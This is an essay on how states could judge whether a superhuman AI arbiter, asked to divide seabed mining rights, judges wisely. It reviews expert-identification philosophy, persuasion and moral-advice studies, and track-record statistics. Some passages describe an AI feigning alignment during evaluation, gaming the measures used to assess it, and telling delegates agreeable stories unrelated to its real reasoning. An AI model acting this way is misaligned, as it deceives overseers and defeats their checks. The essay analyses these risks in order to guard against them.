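# Verifying the wisdom of an arbiter whose reasoning exceeds human understanding

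## What it means to check a judge wiser than oneself

An arbiter, such as a court, a referee or a trade dispute panel, settles questions with binding effect on others. People who must live with an arbiter's rulings usually have some way of telling whether it judges well. They can read its reasons, ask someone with the same training, or wait to see how things turn out. It is much less clear which of these checks would still work if the arbiter were an AI system with better judgement than any human. Wisdom here means reliably good judgement about what to do, including which goals to pursue. A system could be extremely good at reaching any goal it is given and still lack wisdom, because it has no sense of which goals are worth reaching.

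### A case: dividing the seabed

The ocean floor beyond national waters holds fist-sized nodules rich in manganese, cobalt and nickel. Under *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed and its resources are the "common heritage of mankind". No state may claim sovereignty over any of it, and the International Seabed Authority must provide for the "equitable sharing" of the economic benefits. The authority has debated its mining rules for more than a decade, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Can nations agree how to mine the sea?* The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026), listed benefit-sharing among the issues that the authority's council left unresolved in March 2026. The 172 member states ended their annual session that summer without a set of rules, as blue News reported in *Deep-sea mining*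 (2026).

Suppose the deadlock lasts and the states turn to an AI system. Its makers claim, and many people believe, that it judges better than any human. The states ask it to set permanent rules for who may mine, where and how much, and for how to split the proceeds among all countries, including those with no coast. The system returns a formula with its reasons. Economists, ecologists and lawyers study the reasons for years and cannot follow them. The formula gives some states far less than they hoped for and closes a third of the seabed to mining. Should the states adopt it? If most of them want to, may they impose it on the rest?

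The case is invented, and much more than nodules could be at stake. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars any nation from owning the Moon but leaves open whether countries or companies may extract and own its resources, as International Business Times' *Who Owns the Moon?* explains. Almost all the resources anyone could ever use lie outside the solar system, and *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* concludes that deciding who owns them means deciding almost everything that will ever happen.

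### Why a doctor is easier to trust

People rely every day on judgements they cannot assess. A patient who knows no medicine still takes the pills a doctor prescribes. Philosophers, most notably Alvin Goldman, have asked how a layperson can have good reason to trust one supposed expert over another. But the patient has help that the states in the seabed case lack.

Part of that help comes from other doctors. A colleague can look at the same scan, and a medical board can withdraw a licence. The patient relies on people who understand, even without knowing who they are. But no human expert understands the seabed formula. Another AI system might, but the states would then need grounds for trusting that system too.

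The patient also finds out fairly soon whether the treatment worked. Engineers who build AI systems depend heavily on this kind of feedback. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (Lazar, 2022) describes how they adjust a model until it scores well on a benchmark, without knowing why it works. This is reasonable when a benchmark exists, but there is none for managing the seabed. The nodules took millions of years to form, and a scientific study of one company's test found that collecting them could reduce the abundance and diversity of seabed life by 30%. The grandchildren of the people who adopted a quota may be the first to learn whether it was wise, and even they will not see how the oceans would have fared under a different rule.

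A doctor and patient mostly agree that the aim is for the patient to get well, although it is for the patient to say whether a few more months are worth a harsh treatment, and good doctors ask. The states have no such common aim. The convention requires particular consideration for the needs of developing countries but leaves open how much weight that carries. More than 45 countries want no mining until scientists have clarified its effects on the marine environment. Better science would settle some of this dispute, but not how to weigh a poor country's income against the survival of a deep-sea sponge. Some people will doubt that this question has a right answer for any arbiter to find, and will see the formula as one more preference.

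Finally, a patient can stop taking the pills, but some decisions have effects that are hard to undo. The forum post *carving up the future* describes how Spain and Portugal took only 15 months after Columbus's first voyage to negotiate a treaty that split the Americas between them. They had no maps, only accounts of a single trip to the Caribbean, and they did not agree that Columbus had found a new continent. Brazilians speak Portuguese today because of the line they drew. The founders of Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began with interim agreements instead. They opened talks on permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

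Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) grants that most people would rather put off lasting agreements until they know more, but argues that some deals that benefit every side are possible only while the parties share the same uncertainty. In the seabed case, a state that cannot tell whether its own companies will lead the mining industry may accept an even split, but it has less reason to once it knows that they will. Permanent rules therefore serve a purpose there, though they also can't be changed if the parties find that they trusted the wrong expert.

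### Hidden reasons and reasons beyond human reach

Reasoning can be inaccessible because it is kept secret or because people cannot understand it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, in sentencing, but required warnings about the program's limits. The company behind COMPAS claimed trade-secret protection for its method, and the court could not compel disclosure. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, classes this as opacity without incomprehensibility. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and a person with some training could follow what it does if the company disclosed its method.

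Reasoning is opaque when people cannot see it, either because someone keeps it secret or because the tools for reading it are missing. Incomprehensible reasoning is worse, because people could not follow it even if they had all of it in front of them. The difference matters in practice. Outsiders could not look inside COMPAS, but they could still compare its predictions with what defendants went on to do. Rost cites their findings that COMPAS showed large racial disparities and was no more accurate than untrained volunteers with a little information about each case.

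An argument can be incomprehensible because it is too long. If the case for the seabed formula ran to a billion simple steps, a person who read one step a second for eight hours a day would need about 95 years to finish. Nothing would be hidden from this reader, and no better instrument would help. Length may still be the milder problem, since ten thousand readers could divide the steps and each vouch for a portion, although none of them would grasp why the formula is right. If the argument instead depended on a concept that no human has and no teacher could convey, much as a dog cannot be taught what a mortgage is, no reader could vouch for any step that used it. By contrast, a human judge's 200-page opinion may be tiring, but as Rost points out, a diligent reader can get through it, because judge and reader have the same kind of mind.

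Present-day AI systems don't fall clearly on either side of the line. Lazar uses "opacity" more broadly, to cover secrecy, complexity and what he calls inscrutability. Models that learn from data may weigh billions of relations among variables, with sudden jumps and reversals that human analysts struggle to understand. Better tools may make all of this understandable to people, or some of it may remain beyond them. Rost concedes that the answer matters a good deal, because if the trouble is only opacity, it is a problem for engineers.

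He expects that an arbiter far above human level would be incomprehensible. If its advantage comes from mental operations that humans cannot perform, it would lose that advantage by reasoning in human terms. This holds for that kind of advantage, but there are others. Some arguments are very hard to find but easy to follow once found, and a system that excelled mainly at finding them could explain itself fully. The seabed case assumes the harder situation, in which the explanation fails.

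### Judging the ruling, judging the arbiter

The states can check the decision, by asking whether the formula is right, or the decider, by asking how reliably the system that produced it gets such questions right. If they check the decider, they then rely on it for this formula. Patients mostly check the decider, and when nobody can follow the reasons, that may be almost the only option.

Suppose the states somehow established that the system is right 99 times in 100 on questions of this kind. That would be an excellent record for an adviser they consulted every week, because they could correct its occasional mistakes. But here they are asking only once, and the ruling will be final. They cannot tell from the record alone whether this is the one case in 100 that the system gets wrong. A single good ruling would also be weak evidence that the arbiter is reliable, since a poor judge is sometimes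 lucky.

People who cannot follow a system's reasoning might have no way to confirm that it is wise, even if it is. They might also mistake a mediocre system for a wise one because it passes every test they know how to set. Their trust is warranted when their own evidence supports it, even if the system turns out to be unreliable.

Feeling that one understands something is poor evidence that one does. Lazar holds that an explanation must bring its audience to a justified understanding, and he notes that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory no doubt think they understand American politics. What counts as justified depends on the audience's purposes and abilities, so an explanation that satisfies a specialist may be useless to everyone else. An AI system could satisfy each delegation with a simple, agreeable story about the formula, even if the story had nothing to do with how the system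 arrived at its answer.

It also matters whether the system's formula is advice or a directive. States can weigh advice against other considerations, amend it or set it aside, whereas a directive binds even those who remain unconvinced. In Rost's reading, the Wisconsin court relied on this difference when it allowed a COMPAS score to inform a sentence but not to determine it. That arrangement works as long as the judge can form an independent view of the defendant. A delegate who cannot assess the seabed formula, and who believes the system's judgment is better than hers, has little basis for rejecting it. She may end up adopting whatever the system recommends, even though she is formally free to refuse.

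That freedom still has value, because she can use it if the system's reputation collapses or her own citizens object, and her acceptance doesn't commit any other country. A directive meant to settle the matter for everyone would also have to cover the United States, which does not belong to the Seabed Authority and has moved to license mining in international waters on its own.

### How an arbiter can go wrong

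An arbiter may lack competence. It might overestimate how fast life on the sea floor recovers, or misjudge what fairness to landlocked countries requires. An honest mistake about fairness also counts as a lack of competence, because wisdom includes judgement about ends.

Bad aims are a separate problem from incompetence. A system could identify the fair division and still recommend another, because training had given it a goal of its own or because the company or government that built it wanted a larger share. Greater capability makes incompetence less likely, but it does not by itself improve a system's aims, and it makes bad aims more dangerous. Rost assumes that the arbiter at least tries to fulfil its mandate, and still finds serious problems of governance. States considering a real formula could not take that for granted.

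A deceptive arbiter might feign expertise it lacks or hide its goals. AI researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that appears to share its designers' goals during evaluation but pursues different ones in use. The states would reject an openly incompetent or partisan arbiter before it ruled on anything. A deceptive one is a more serious threat to any scheme of checking because it makes the evidence the scheme depends on unreliable.

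An arbiter of much greater ability could spoil the evidence about itself without lying because, as Rost notes, it could anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it. For example, if the states had agreed to judge the seabed rules by yearly payments to developing countries, the system could deliver thirty years of rising payments and then a collapse in the thirty-first.

A check that catches one kind of failure may miss another. An examination with known answers will expose incompetence, but it reveals almost nothing about a system's aims, since a partisan system has every reason to answer well. A close study of the system's aims, if anyone could do it, would not show whether the system knows enough about a subject such as sponges.

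### Two questions

The seabed case raises a question about evidence and a question about rights. The question about evidence is what could give people who cannot follow the system's reasoning good grounds for relying on it. They might look for the signs laypeople use to identify experts, study the system's past results, or try to read its reasoning directly. They might also have AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, or test for traits that tend to accompany good judgement, such as consistency.

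The question about rights concerns legitimacy, which is the right to rule or, at the least, permission to make and enforce decisions for others. Suppose the states had excellent evidence that the formula was the best available. Philosophers disagree about whether competence alone would entitle the system, or the states that believe in it, to impose the formula on a country that refuses. They also disagree about whether power can be rightful when the people under it cannot tell that it is. A government could be convinced that the formula is wise and still deny that anyone may force it on a neighbour, or think the formula mistaken and accept it because it had agreed beforehand to abide by the result.

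## How a novice can pick out an expert

Most people are novices about most things, and cannot assess a claim about medicine or marine ecology by its content. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked what a novice can reasonably do when two supposed experts contradict each other. He was partly answering the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as necessarily blind. Goldman agreed that the novice lacks the expert's reasons, but thought she could have her own reasons to believe that the expert's are good. For example, a delegate who cannot follow a model of how sediment spreads may still know that the woman who built it has been right about sediment many times.

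Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can assess it and exoteric if novices can too. An expert's argument usually contains many esoteric claims, and a novice is also poorly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman therefore lists five sources of evidence about the experts themselves. A novice can watch how the rivals argue, count how many other experts side with each, look up their credentials, ask what they stand to gain, and check how often they have been right before.

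Goldman had in mind situations like that of a juror listening to two expert witnesses. The states in the seabed case have a single system that supposedly judges better than any human. Some of Goldman's sources of evidence depend on equal rivals or senior colleagues, and the system has neither.

### Counting the experts who agree

If nine experts in ten back a claim, a novice will usually take this as strong support. Goldman used some elementary probability theory to show that it may be very weak. When the novice learns that expert X believes a hypothesis H, she should multiply her odds on H by this ratio:

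P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)

If a second expert, Y, turns out to agree, she should multiply by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

Suppose X accepts 80% of the true claims in the field and 20% of the false ones. The first ratio is four, so a novice who began with even odds should now be 80% confident. If Y is equally accurate and judges independently, the second ratio is also four, and her confidence should rise to 94%. But if Y is a disciple who believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are one, and her confidence should stay at 80%, no matter how many such disciples agree.

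Even if Y is an imperfect disciple who repeats X's opinions only 40% of the time, Y's agreement adds nothing as long as that rate is the same for X's true and false opinions. Y's agreement is evidence to the extent that Y would have been more likely to disagree if X had been wrong. This could be the case if Y ran a separate experiment, or went through X's reasons, raised objections X never considered and found that they fail. Goldman thinks novices can often expect this much independence from scientists, so near-unanimity among them carries weight. When a field is more evenly split, he thinks the number of experts on each side settles little by itself, because the smaller group may be more reliable and less prone to copying. For example, he would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

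Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, rejects the principle that agreement without independence is worthless. He holds that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of the guru and the rumour are unconvincing. A disciple's agreement could be informative. If Y watched twenty candidates at work for a year before deciding to follow X in everything, Y will repeat X's mistakes, but a novice who knew nothing about X learns from Y's agreement that a careful observer picked X out.

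Coady does find an important truth behind Goldman's principle, which he explains using the economics of information cascades. In a cascade, people choose in turn, and each can see the earlier choices. After a few identical choices, it makes sense for the next person to copy them and disregard her own evidence, so her choice and those after it add no information. Coady ends with a qualified defence of relying on the number of experts on each side.

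In the seabed case, human experts who endorse the formula cannot have checked it, because they cannot follow the reasoning behind it. At best they resemble the disciple who chose carefully, so their endorsement is only as good as their reasons for trusting the system. Ten thousand copies of the system would agree with one another even if the formula were wrong. Other AI systems might be more independent, unless their makers trained them on much the same material and gave them the same blind spots.

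Counting experts could also lead a novice to make the opposite mistake and reject a correct answer. An arbiter wiser than every human will sometimes be right when an entire human profession is wrong, and the count will then favor the profession. The novice could avoid this mistake by giving the arbiter's opinion more weight than the profession's, but she would first have to learn in some other way that the arbiter is more reliable.

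### Credentials, motives and results

Credentials are also a form of agreement, because a university or a medical board certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts that its members regard as fundamental. Human boards could certify an AI system up to their own level, for example by examining it in marine biology and international law, and a pass would rule out a crude impostor. But the states want to rely on the system where its judgement goes beyond the examiners'. An examiner who disagrees with an answer there cannot tell whether the system has made a mistake or noticed something she missed.

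In *Experts*, Grundmann argues that expert agreement helps only people who already know who the experts are. He thinks laypeople can escape this circularity by trusting science as an institution. When science works properly, it admits only trained or talented people, excludes no viewpoint, rewards rigour and keeps competition open. A layperson can therefore treat its members as experts in a minimal sense and follow their consensus, until she learns that the institution has broken its own rules, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko.

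This rule is sensible for a person deciding about vaccines, but it is harder to apply to an arbiter that has no peers to compete with it or criticise it. A field of rival AI systems, built by separate groups and rewarded for exposing one another's errors, would come closer to what Grundmann describes. A layperson would still need reason to think that this field selects for good judgement as science, at its best, selects for competence.

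Grundmann also considers whether an expert can reveal herself by teaching. He doubts it, because astrologers and phrenologists taught their subjects successfully for generations. Teaching is better evidence when a novice can see that the pupils have improved. If a chess coach's pupils start winning tournaments, even people who don't play can conclude that the coach knows something. An arbiter might likewise teach engineers to build better collecting machines, but it could not teach the reasoning behind the seabed formula if that reasoning is beyond any pupil.

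Evidence of interest or bias is often easier to find. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can see why that matters without knowing any pharmacology. A bias shared by a whole field is harder for her to detect, because the other experts she might consult have it too.

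The states could ask similar questions about the system's makers, such as who paid for the system, whether the company has mining clients, and whether the formula favours the country where the company is based. A suspicious answer would be a good reason for caution, but a clean one would be a weaker reason for trust because, as Grundmann observes, plenty of honest and impartial people have no expertise. The company's accounts also wouldn't show a goal that the system had acquired in training.

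Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answer when she gives it can sometimes check it later, because a claim can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who has no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can tell when it runs again. Luck is an unlikely explanation for this kind of success, because a mechanic or a doctor picks one remedy out of thousands. Goldman adds that experts with a proven record can vouch for others, including those they have trained.

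A track record loses less of its value than the other sources of evidence when the arbiter is superhuman, because a novice can confirm an eclipse whatever produced the prediction. But it covers only results that people can observe, and a working repair may be weaker evidence than it seems. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. How long a record would have to be, and what it could establish about a single permanent ruling, are statistical questions that need separate treatment.

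### Winning the argument

Goldman distinguishes two ways a novice could learn from watching experts argue. She might see for herself that one side's premises are true and support its conclusion, but this is rarely possible when the premises are esoteric. Or she might notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman treats this as a real but inconclusive sign of expertise. He is more hesitant about quick and smooth replies, since practised debaters and well-coached witnesses produce them too.

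Levy (2024) is much less hopeful in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. A novice could avoid being fooled by giving credit only for good objections and correct answers, but as Grundmann points out, she would have to be an expert to do that.

Experiments now give some idea of how far skill in argument can separate from knowledge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI system that argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. A control group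 chatted with an AI system about a nonpolitical topic.

To find the best human persuaders they could, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, all semi-finalists or better at a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. A later experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The AI systems shifted people's views more than any of these groups did.

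| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | Additional shift achieved by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the stance, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. In a separate experiment, canvassers and an AI system each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

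Most of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume and speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views.

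Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

These results weaken the case for recognising an expert by how well she argues. Winning an argument is evidence of being right only if those who are right win more often than those who are wrong. The participants could barely detect errors, and much of the systems' success came from fast replies, which Goldman had considered one of the weaker signs of expertise. An arbiter trying to get the states to accept a bad formula could presumably argue for it very well.

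This evidence is limited because the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the effect faded. Participants contacted again five to ten months later retained only 1.9 points of an initial 12.9-point shift. Each conversation also involved only one persuader, whereas Goldman's novice watches two experts, either of whom can expose the other's false claims. Experiments with opposed debaters test that arrangement more directly.

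### Whether using the criteria takes expertise

Levy's main objection applies to all five sources. He accepts that they are the right things to look at and that people do look at them, but he argues that a novice can't use them well in a serious dispute without the expertise she lacks.

Levy thinks a novice will struggle to judge whether experts who agree are independent of one another. Scientists rely on each other constantly. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and papers may have hundreds of authors who could not repeat each other's work. Some of this dependence is healthy, and some of it may be the groupthink that climate contrarians allege. Levy says that telling the two apart requires detailed knowledge of the field, since the right amount of deference differs between glaciology and computational linguistics. Credentials are also hard for a novice to use, because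 long-running disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when experts judge questions outside their own field, and they regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy thinks a novice who tries to decide between experts does much the same thing with even less knowledge.

He argues that the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts a university will trust its professors, and someone who trusts a newspaper will trust the people it presents as authorities. Climate sceptics also do this, but they start by trusting different institutions, so telling them to check credentials would change nothing. The criteria therefore help people who already trust reliable institutions, but not those who trust unreliable ones or don't know whom to trust.

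The criteria therefore have only a modest use. They screen out some charlatans, and a reminder to look for a financial interest occasionally helps. Levy would put more effort into improving the settings in which people decide whom to trust, so that the signs of reliability novices respond to more often indicate actual reliability. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that arose when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

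Levy's case is weakest where anyone can see the results. He grants that nobody needs expertise to confirm an eclipse, and adds that disputes of this sort don't last. But suppose the system has an excellent and undisputed record in forecasting storms and designing drugs. The states trust their national academies, the academies trust a team of evaluators, and the evaluators have tested the system on thousands of questions with known answers. Even if the tests are sound and the trust is justified, the states must still decide whether skill on those questions carries over to dividing the seabed permanently, and nobody involved is an expert on that. Levy describes a similar dispute during the COVID-19 pandemic over whether epidemiologists or economists were better placed to judge lockdowns, though there both sides had relevant records.

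In *Non experts*, Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) complain that Goldman and his successors imagine a competent and unbiased novice. Drawing on the work of the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, they describe actual people as fairly vigilant. They consider a source's past performance, its diligence and whether the majority agrees, which is close to what Goldman recommends. They also check whether a message fits what they already believe. This protects them from a good deal of nonsense, but it also makes them less likely to believe an adviser who knows better than they do. Delegates who judge an arbiter by how reasonable its answers sound will tend to favour one that shares their opinions.

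### Experts about values

Biology and economics cannot settle how the seabed formula should weigh incomes against species. An expert on that question would be a moral expert, and it is even less clear how a novice could recognise one.

In Plato's early dialogue the *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether anyone can tell a genuine doctor from an impostor. A person would have to question the supposed doctor about health and disease, and only someone who knows medicine can tell whether the answers are right. Someone who could recognise knowledge in general but knew no medicine could discover at most that the doctor has some kind of knowledge.

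Goldman's reply is fairly convincing for medicine, because a patient who cannot assess a diagnosis can still tell whether she recovers. Moral advice has no obvious counterpart to recovery. The philosopher Michael Cholbi named this the credentials problem in 2007. Moral experts could recognise one another, but they do not need the advice. The people who do need it know too little to tell whether it is correct, so the problem arises even if moral experts exist.

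Sarah McGrath, who has written on moral deference, points out that hardly anyone minds taking a stranger's word for the time of a train, yet it seems strange to believe that a practice is wrong only because someone else said so. One possible explanation is that people cannot check a moral adviser's record. Another is that they want to understand why the practice is wrong, and someone else's word cannot give them that understanding. If the second explanation is correct, some of the discomfort would remain even after the states had identified the wisest possible arbiter.

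It is hard to test a supposed moral expert with an examination, because an examination needs agreed answers and ethicists disagree about cases, principles and the theories behind the principles. *MedEthEx*, an early program for advising doctors on ethical dilemmas, illustrates the difficulty. A medical ethicist trained it by scoring possible responses to each case against four duties, such as respecting the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and by saying which response was right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* notes that the program could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it could at best approximate one ethicist's opinions.

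Almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for amusement, but a system that passes a test of such easy questions has shown only minimal moral competence. Hard cases have no generally accepted answers. An examiner who grades by her own answers will measure how closely the system agrees with her, and a wiser system would lose marks where its better judgment led it to disagree. Astronomers with rival theories, by contrast, can at least agree on whether a predicted eclipse occurred.

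Many moral disputes rest on factual disagreements, and an adviser who gets the facts wrong will give poor moral advice however good its values are. The states could therefore partly check the system by comparing its forecasts about fish stocks or incomes with what happens. This would help with a large part of the seabed question, but not with how to weigh incomes against species.

A more ambitious test would use moral questions that people once disputed and have since settled. For example, researchers could train a system only on texts written before 1750 and ask it about slavery. If it reached the modern view on this and a range of similar questions, that would suggest that it can correct for the prejudices in its sources. The test assumes that later opinion is correct, and few questions are suitable. Some texts written before then also argue against slavery, so the system might only be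 repeating a minority view. Even so, the results would be more informative than further tests on easy cases.

The states might also ask people who took the system's advice in their own lives whether, years later, they are glad they did. Their answers would be some evidence, since they know what following the advice was like. But advice can change what people value, and an adviser as persuasive as those in the experiments above could satisfy clients without helping them.

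All these tests assume that some can be better than others at moral judgement. *Limitations of Computational Morality* observes that proposals to build artificial moral experts depend on this assumption, and that it still needs to be examined in light of debates about moral knowledge.

### How people rate moral advice from AI

Several experiments have asked people to rate moral advice from AI systems. In one, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults compared moral evaluations written by people and by OpenAI's GPT-4, without knowing which were which. They rated GPT-4's more highly. However, the human writers were university undergraduates, and the study used only ten pairs of answers. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to how the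 answers were worded.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) made a more demanding comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times column The Ethicist. In the study, 900 people rated advice from Appiah and from GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*). They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that such investigations should be treated with some skepticism because the column's questions are so difficult.

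These raters were laypeople, who might miss subtle mistakes. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, therefore also recruited business students and a small expert panel of academics and clergy. They used 20 dilemmas from the same column, all published after GPT-4's release, and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. One group of the 187 participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale, and scored GPT-4 and Appiah about equally. The other group saw both answers to each dilemma and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. Laypeople picked it in 59.6% of choices, the expert panel in 55.5% and the students in 51.3%, but only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 members of the expert panel took part in this comparison.

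This is the most informative of the three studies because it matched the style and added experts. It gives some reason to think that GPT-4 can write advice that thoughtful people find about as useful as a distinguished ethicist's. It falls far short of showing that either adviser is right, because no one in these studies had an answer key and the ratings measure only what readers thought of the advice. The persuasion experiments show that readers can be badly wrong about the accuracy of what they read, even on factual questions. Newer systems may well earn higher ratings, but those ratings still wouldn't show whether the advice is right.

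High ratings might sometimes even count against an arbiter. Advice that conflicts with its readers' moral assumptions is likely to seem wrong to many of them, even when the assumptions are mistaken. If the states picked whichever system their citizens rated highest, they would be selecting partly for agreement with current opinion, and a system with the goal of being chosen could learn to agree.

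Meincke and colleagues also tested whether people would accept the advice. In an experiment with 642 participants, 72.6% of those who saw only the dilemmas said they would rather hear from a human expert than from an AI system. Among those who read the human's and the AI's advice with the sources labeled, 53.2% preferred the human's, compared with 46.3% of those who read the same advice without labels. Many people who start out opposed to moral advice from AI might thus accept it after seeing some, whether or not the advice is good.

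## Track records

As in Goldman's eclipse example, a novice who can't answer a question herself can still check an expert's prediction by waiting for the event. If the expert keeps getting such questions right, the novice can infer that the expert has some special way of knowing, even if she never learns what it is.

A cure is harder to score than an eclipse prediction because many people recover without treatment. The novice therefore needs evidence that the doctor's patients recover faster than untreated ones. Some successes are also due to luck. Willaime (2015), in *Le problème du novice et des deux experts en épistémologie sociale*, asks what a novice should make of an expert who is often right without good reasons, or of one who is often wrong despite having them. A longer record makes luck a less plausible explanation, and simple arithmetic gives the length required.

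### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has made n decisions, independently of one another, and all of them turned out to be right. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. By the usual 95% standard, the highest error rate still compatible with the record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The solution is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 decisions without a mistake, the bound is therefore about 3%. If the true error rate were higher, a run of 100 without a mistake would happen less than one time in twenty. A single mistake among the 100 raises the bound to about 4.7%. To support the claim that a system is right 99 times in 100, the states would need to see about 300 decisions without a mistake.

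Showing that an arbiter's error rate is below one in a million takes about three million decisions without an error, or more than 8,000 years at one decision a day. Nobody demands that much assurance from a doctor or a referee, but people might reasonably want it from an arbiter whose mistakes are permanent. They could not collect a long enough record of comparable decisions to get it.

The bound also assumes that the states chose the system before they looked at its record. If 1,000 systems each err 5% of the time, about six will get through 100 decisions without a mistake, and a buyer who looks only at those six will wrongly conclude that their error rate is below 3%. The same caution applies to spectacular results. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer of one AI forecasting system turned $35 into $1.94m in seven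 months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. That probably took skill, but the most successful of many traders tend to have been lucky as well.

The decisions also need to be independent. If a system sets 100 fishing quotas using the same model of how fish reproduce, a flaw in the model could make them all wrong, so 100 successes may amount to only a few tests. The bound covers future decisions only if they resemble the past ones, which is the hardest condition to meet in the seabed case.

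### Following whoever has done best

A branch of machine learning theory called prediction with expert advice offers a guarantee that needs neither independence nor resemblance. A novice consults N experts in each of T rounds. After each round she learns how badly each expert's advice did, on a scale from 0 to 1. She gives all the experts equal weight at first and follows the weighted average of their advice. After every round she multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's loss in that round and η is √(8 ln N / T). Her regret is her own total loss minus the total loss of the expert who turns out to have been best. For losses that suit averaging, such as the squared error of a forecast, her regret is at most

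√((T/2) ln N)

With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the novice's regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 a round. An expert who gets one round completely wrong loses about 13% of their weight. With 1,000 experts instead of ten, the bound rises only to 59. It holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes to make her do badly. If she can't average the advice, she can pick one expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and the same bound applies to her expected regret.

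Some philosophers have built on results like this. Huang's *Track Records* cites Herrmann's argument that governments should weigh expert advice by past success, and Schurz's defence of imitating the best performers so far. The guarantee is relative to the advisers available, so a novice with ten bad advisers will do about as well as the least bad of them.

It also assumes repeated rounds. For ten experts and a single round, the formula gives a bound of 1.07, which is more than the most she could lose, so it guarantees nothing about a permanent ruling. She also has to see how well the advice she rejected would have done. That is easy with weather forecasts, but the states would see only one seabed formula in operation. Some methods require only the results of one's own choices, but the standard bound in the example then grows from 34 to about 215.

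Finally, the novice must survive her mistakes. Her early losses matter little because she has hundreds of rounds to do better. But if an early ruling wipes out the life on a stretch of seabed, later good rulings will not bring it back. On a scale that stops at 1, that loss can score the same as a bad year.

### When everyone follows the same record

The novice in this theory only listens, but experts in a scientific community also listen to one another. Huang built a computer model to study what happens when they choose whom to believe by track record. Agents in the model try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads, considering six possibilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each round, every agent tosses the coin once and updates its probabilities on the result, some more accurately than others. The agents then mix in the opinions of those with the best records. Some rely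 mostly on their own tosses and others mostly on testimony. Depending on how selective they are, they consult anywhere from the top 5% to the top 50% of the community.

An agent's record is the average accuracy of its predictions of the next toss, and every agent can see every record. This is about as favourable to track records as a model could be. Huang compared this model with a version in which the agents rank one another but ignore testimony, and averaged the results over 600 runs. Listening to the agents with the best records made the community less accurate overall and greatly weakened the link between an agent's accuracy and the number of agents who trusted it.

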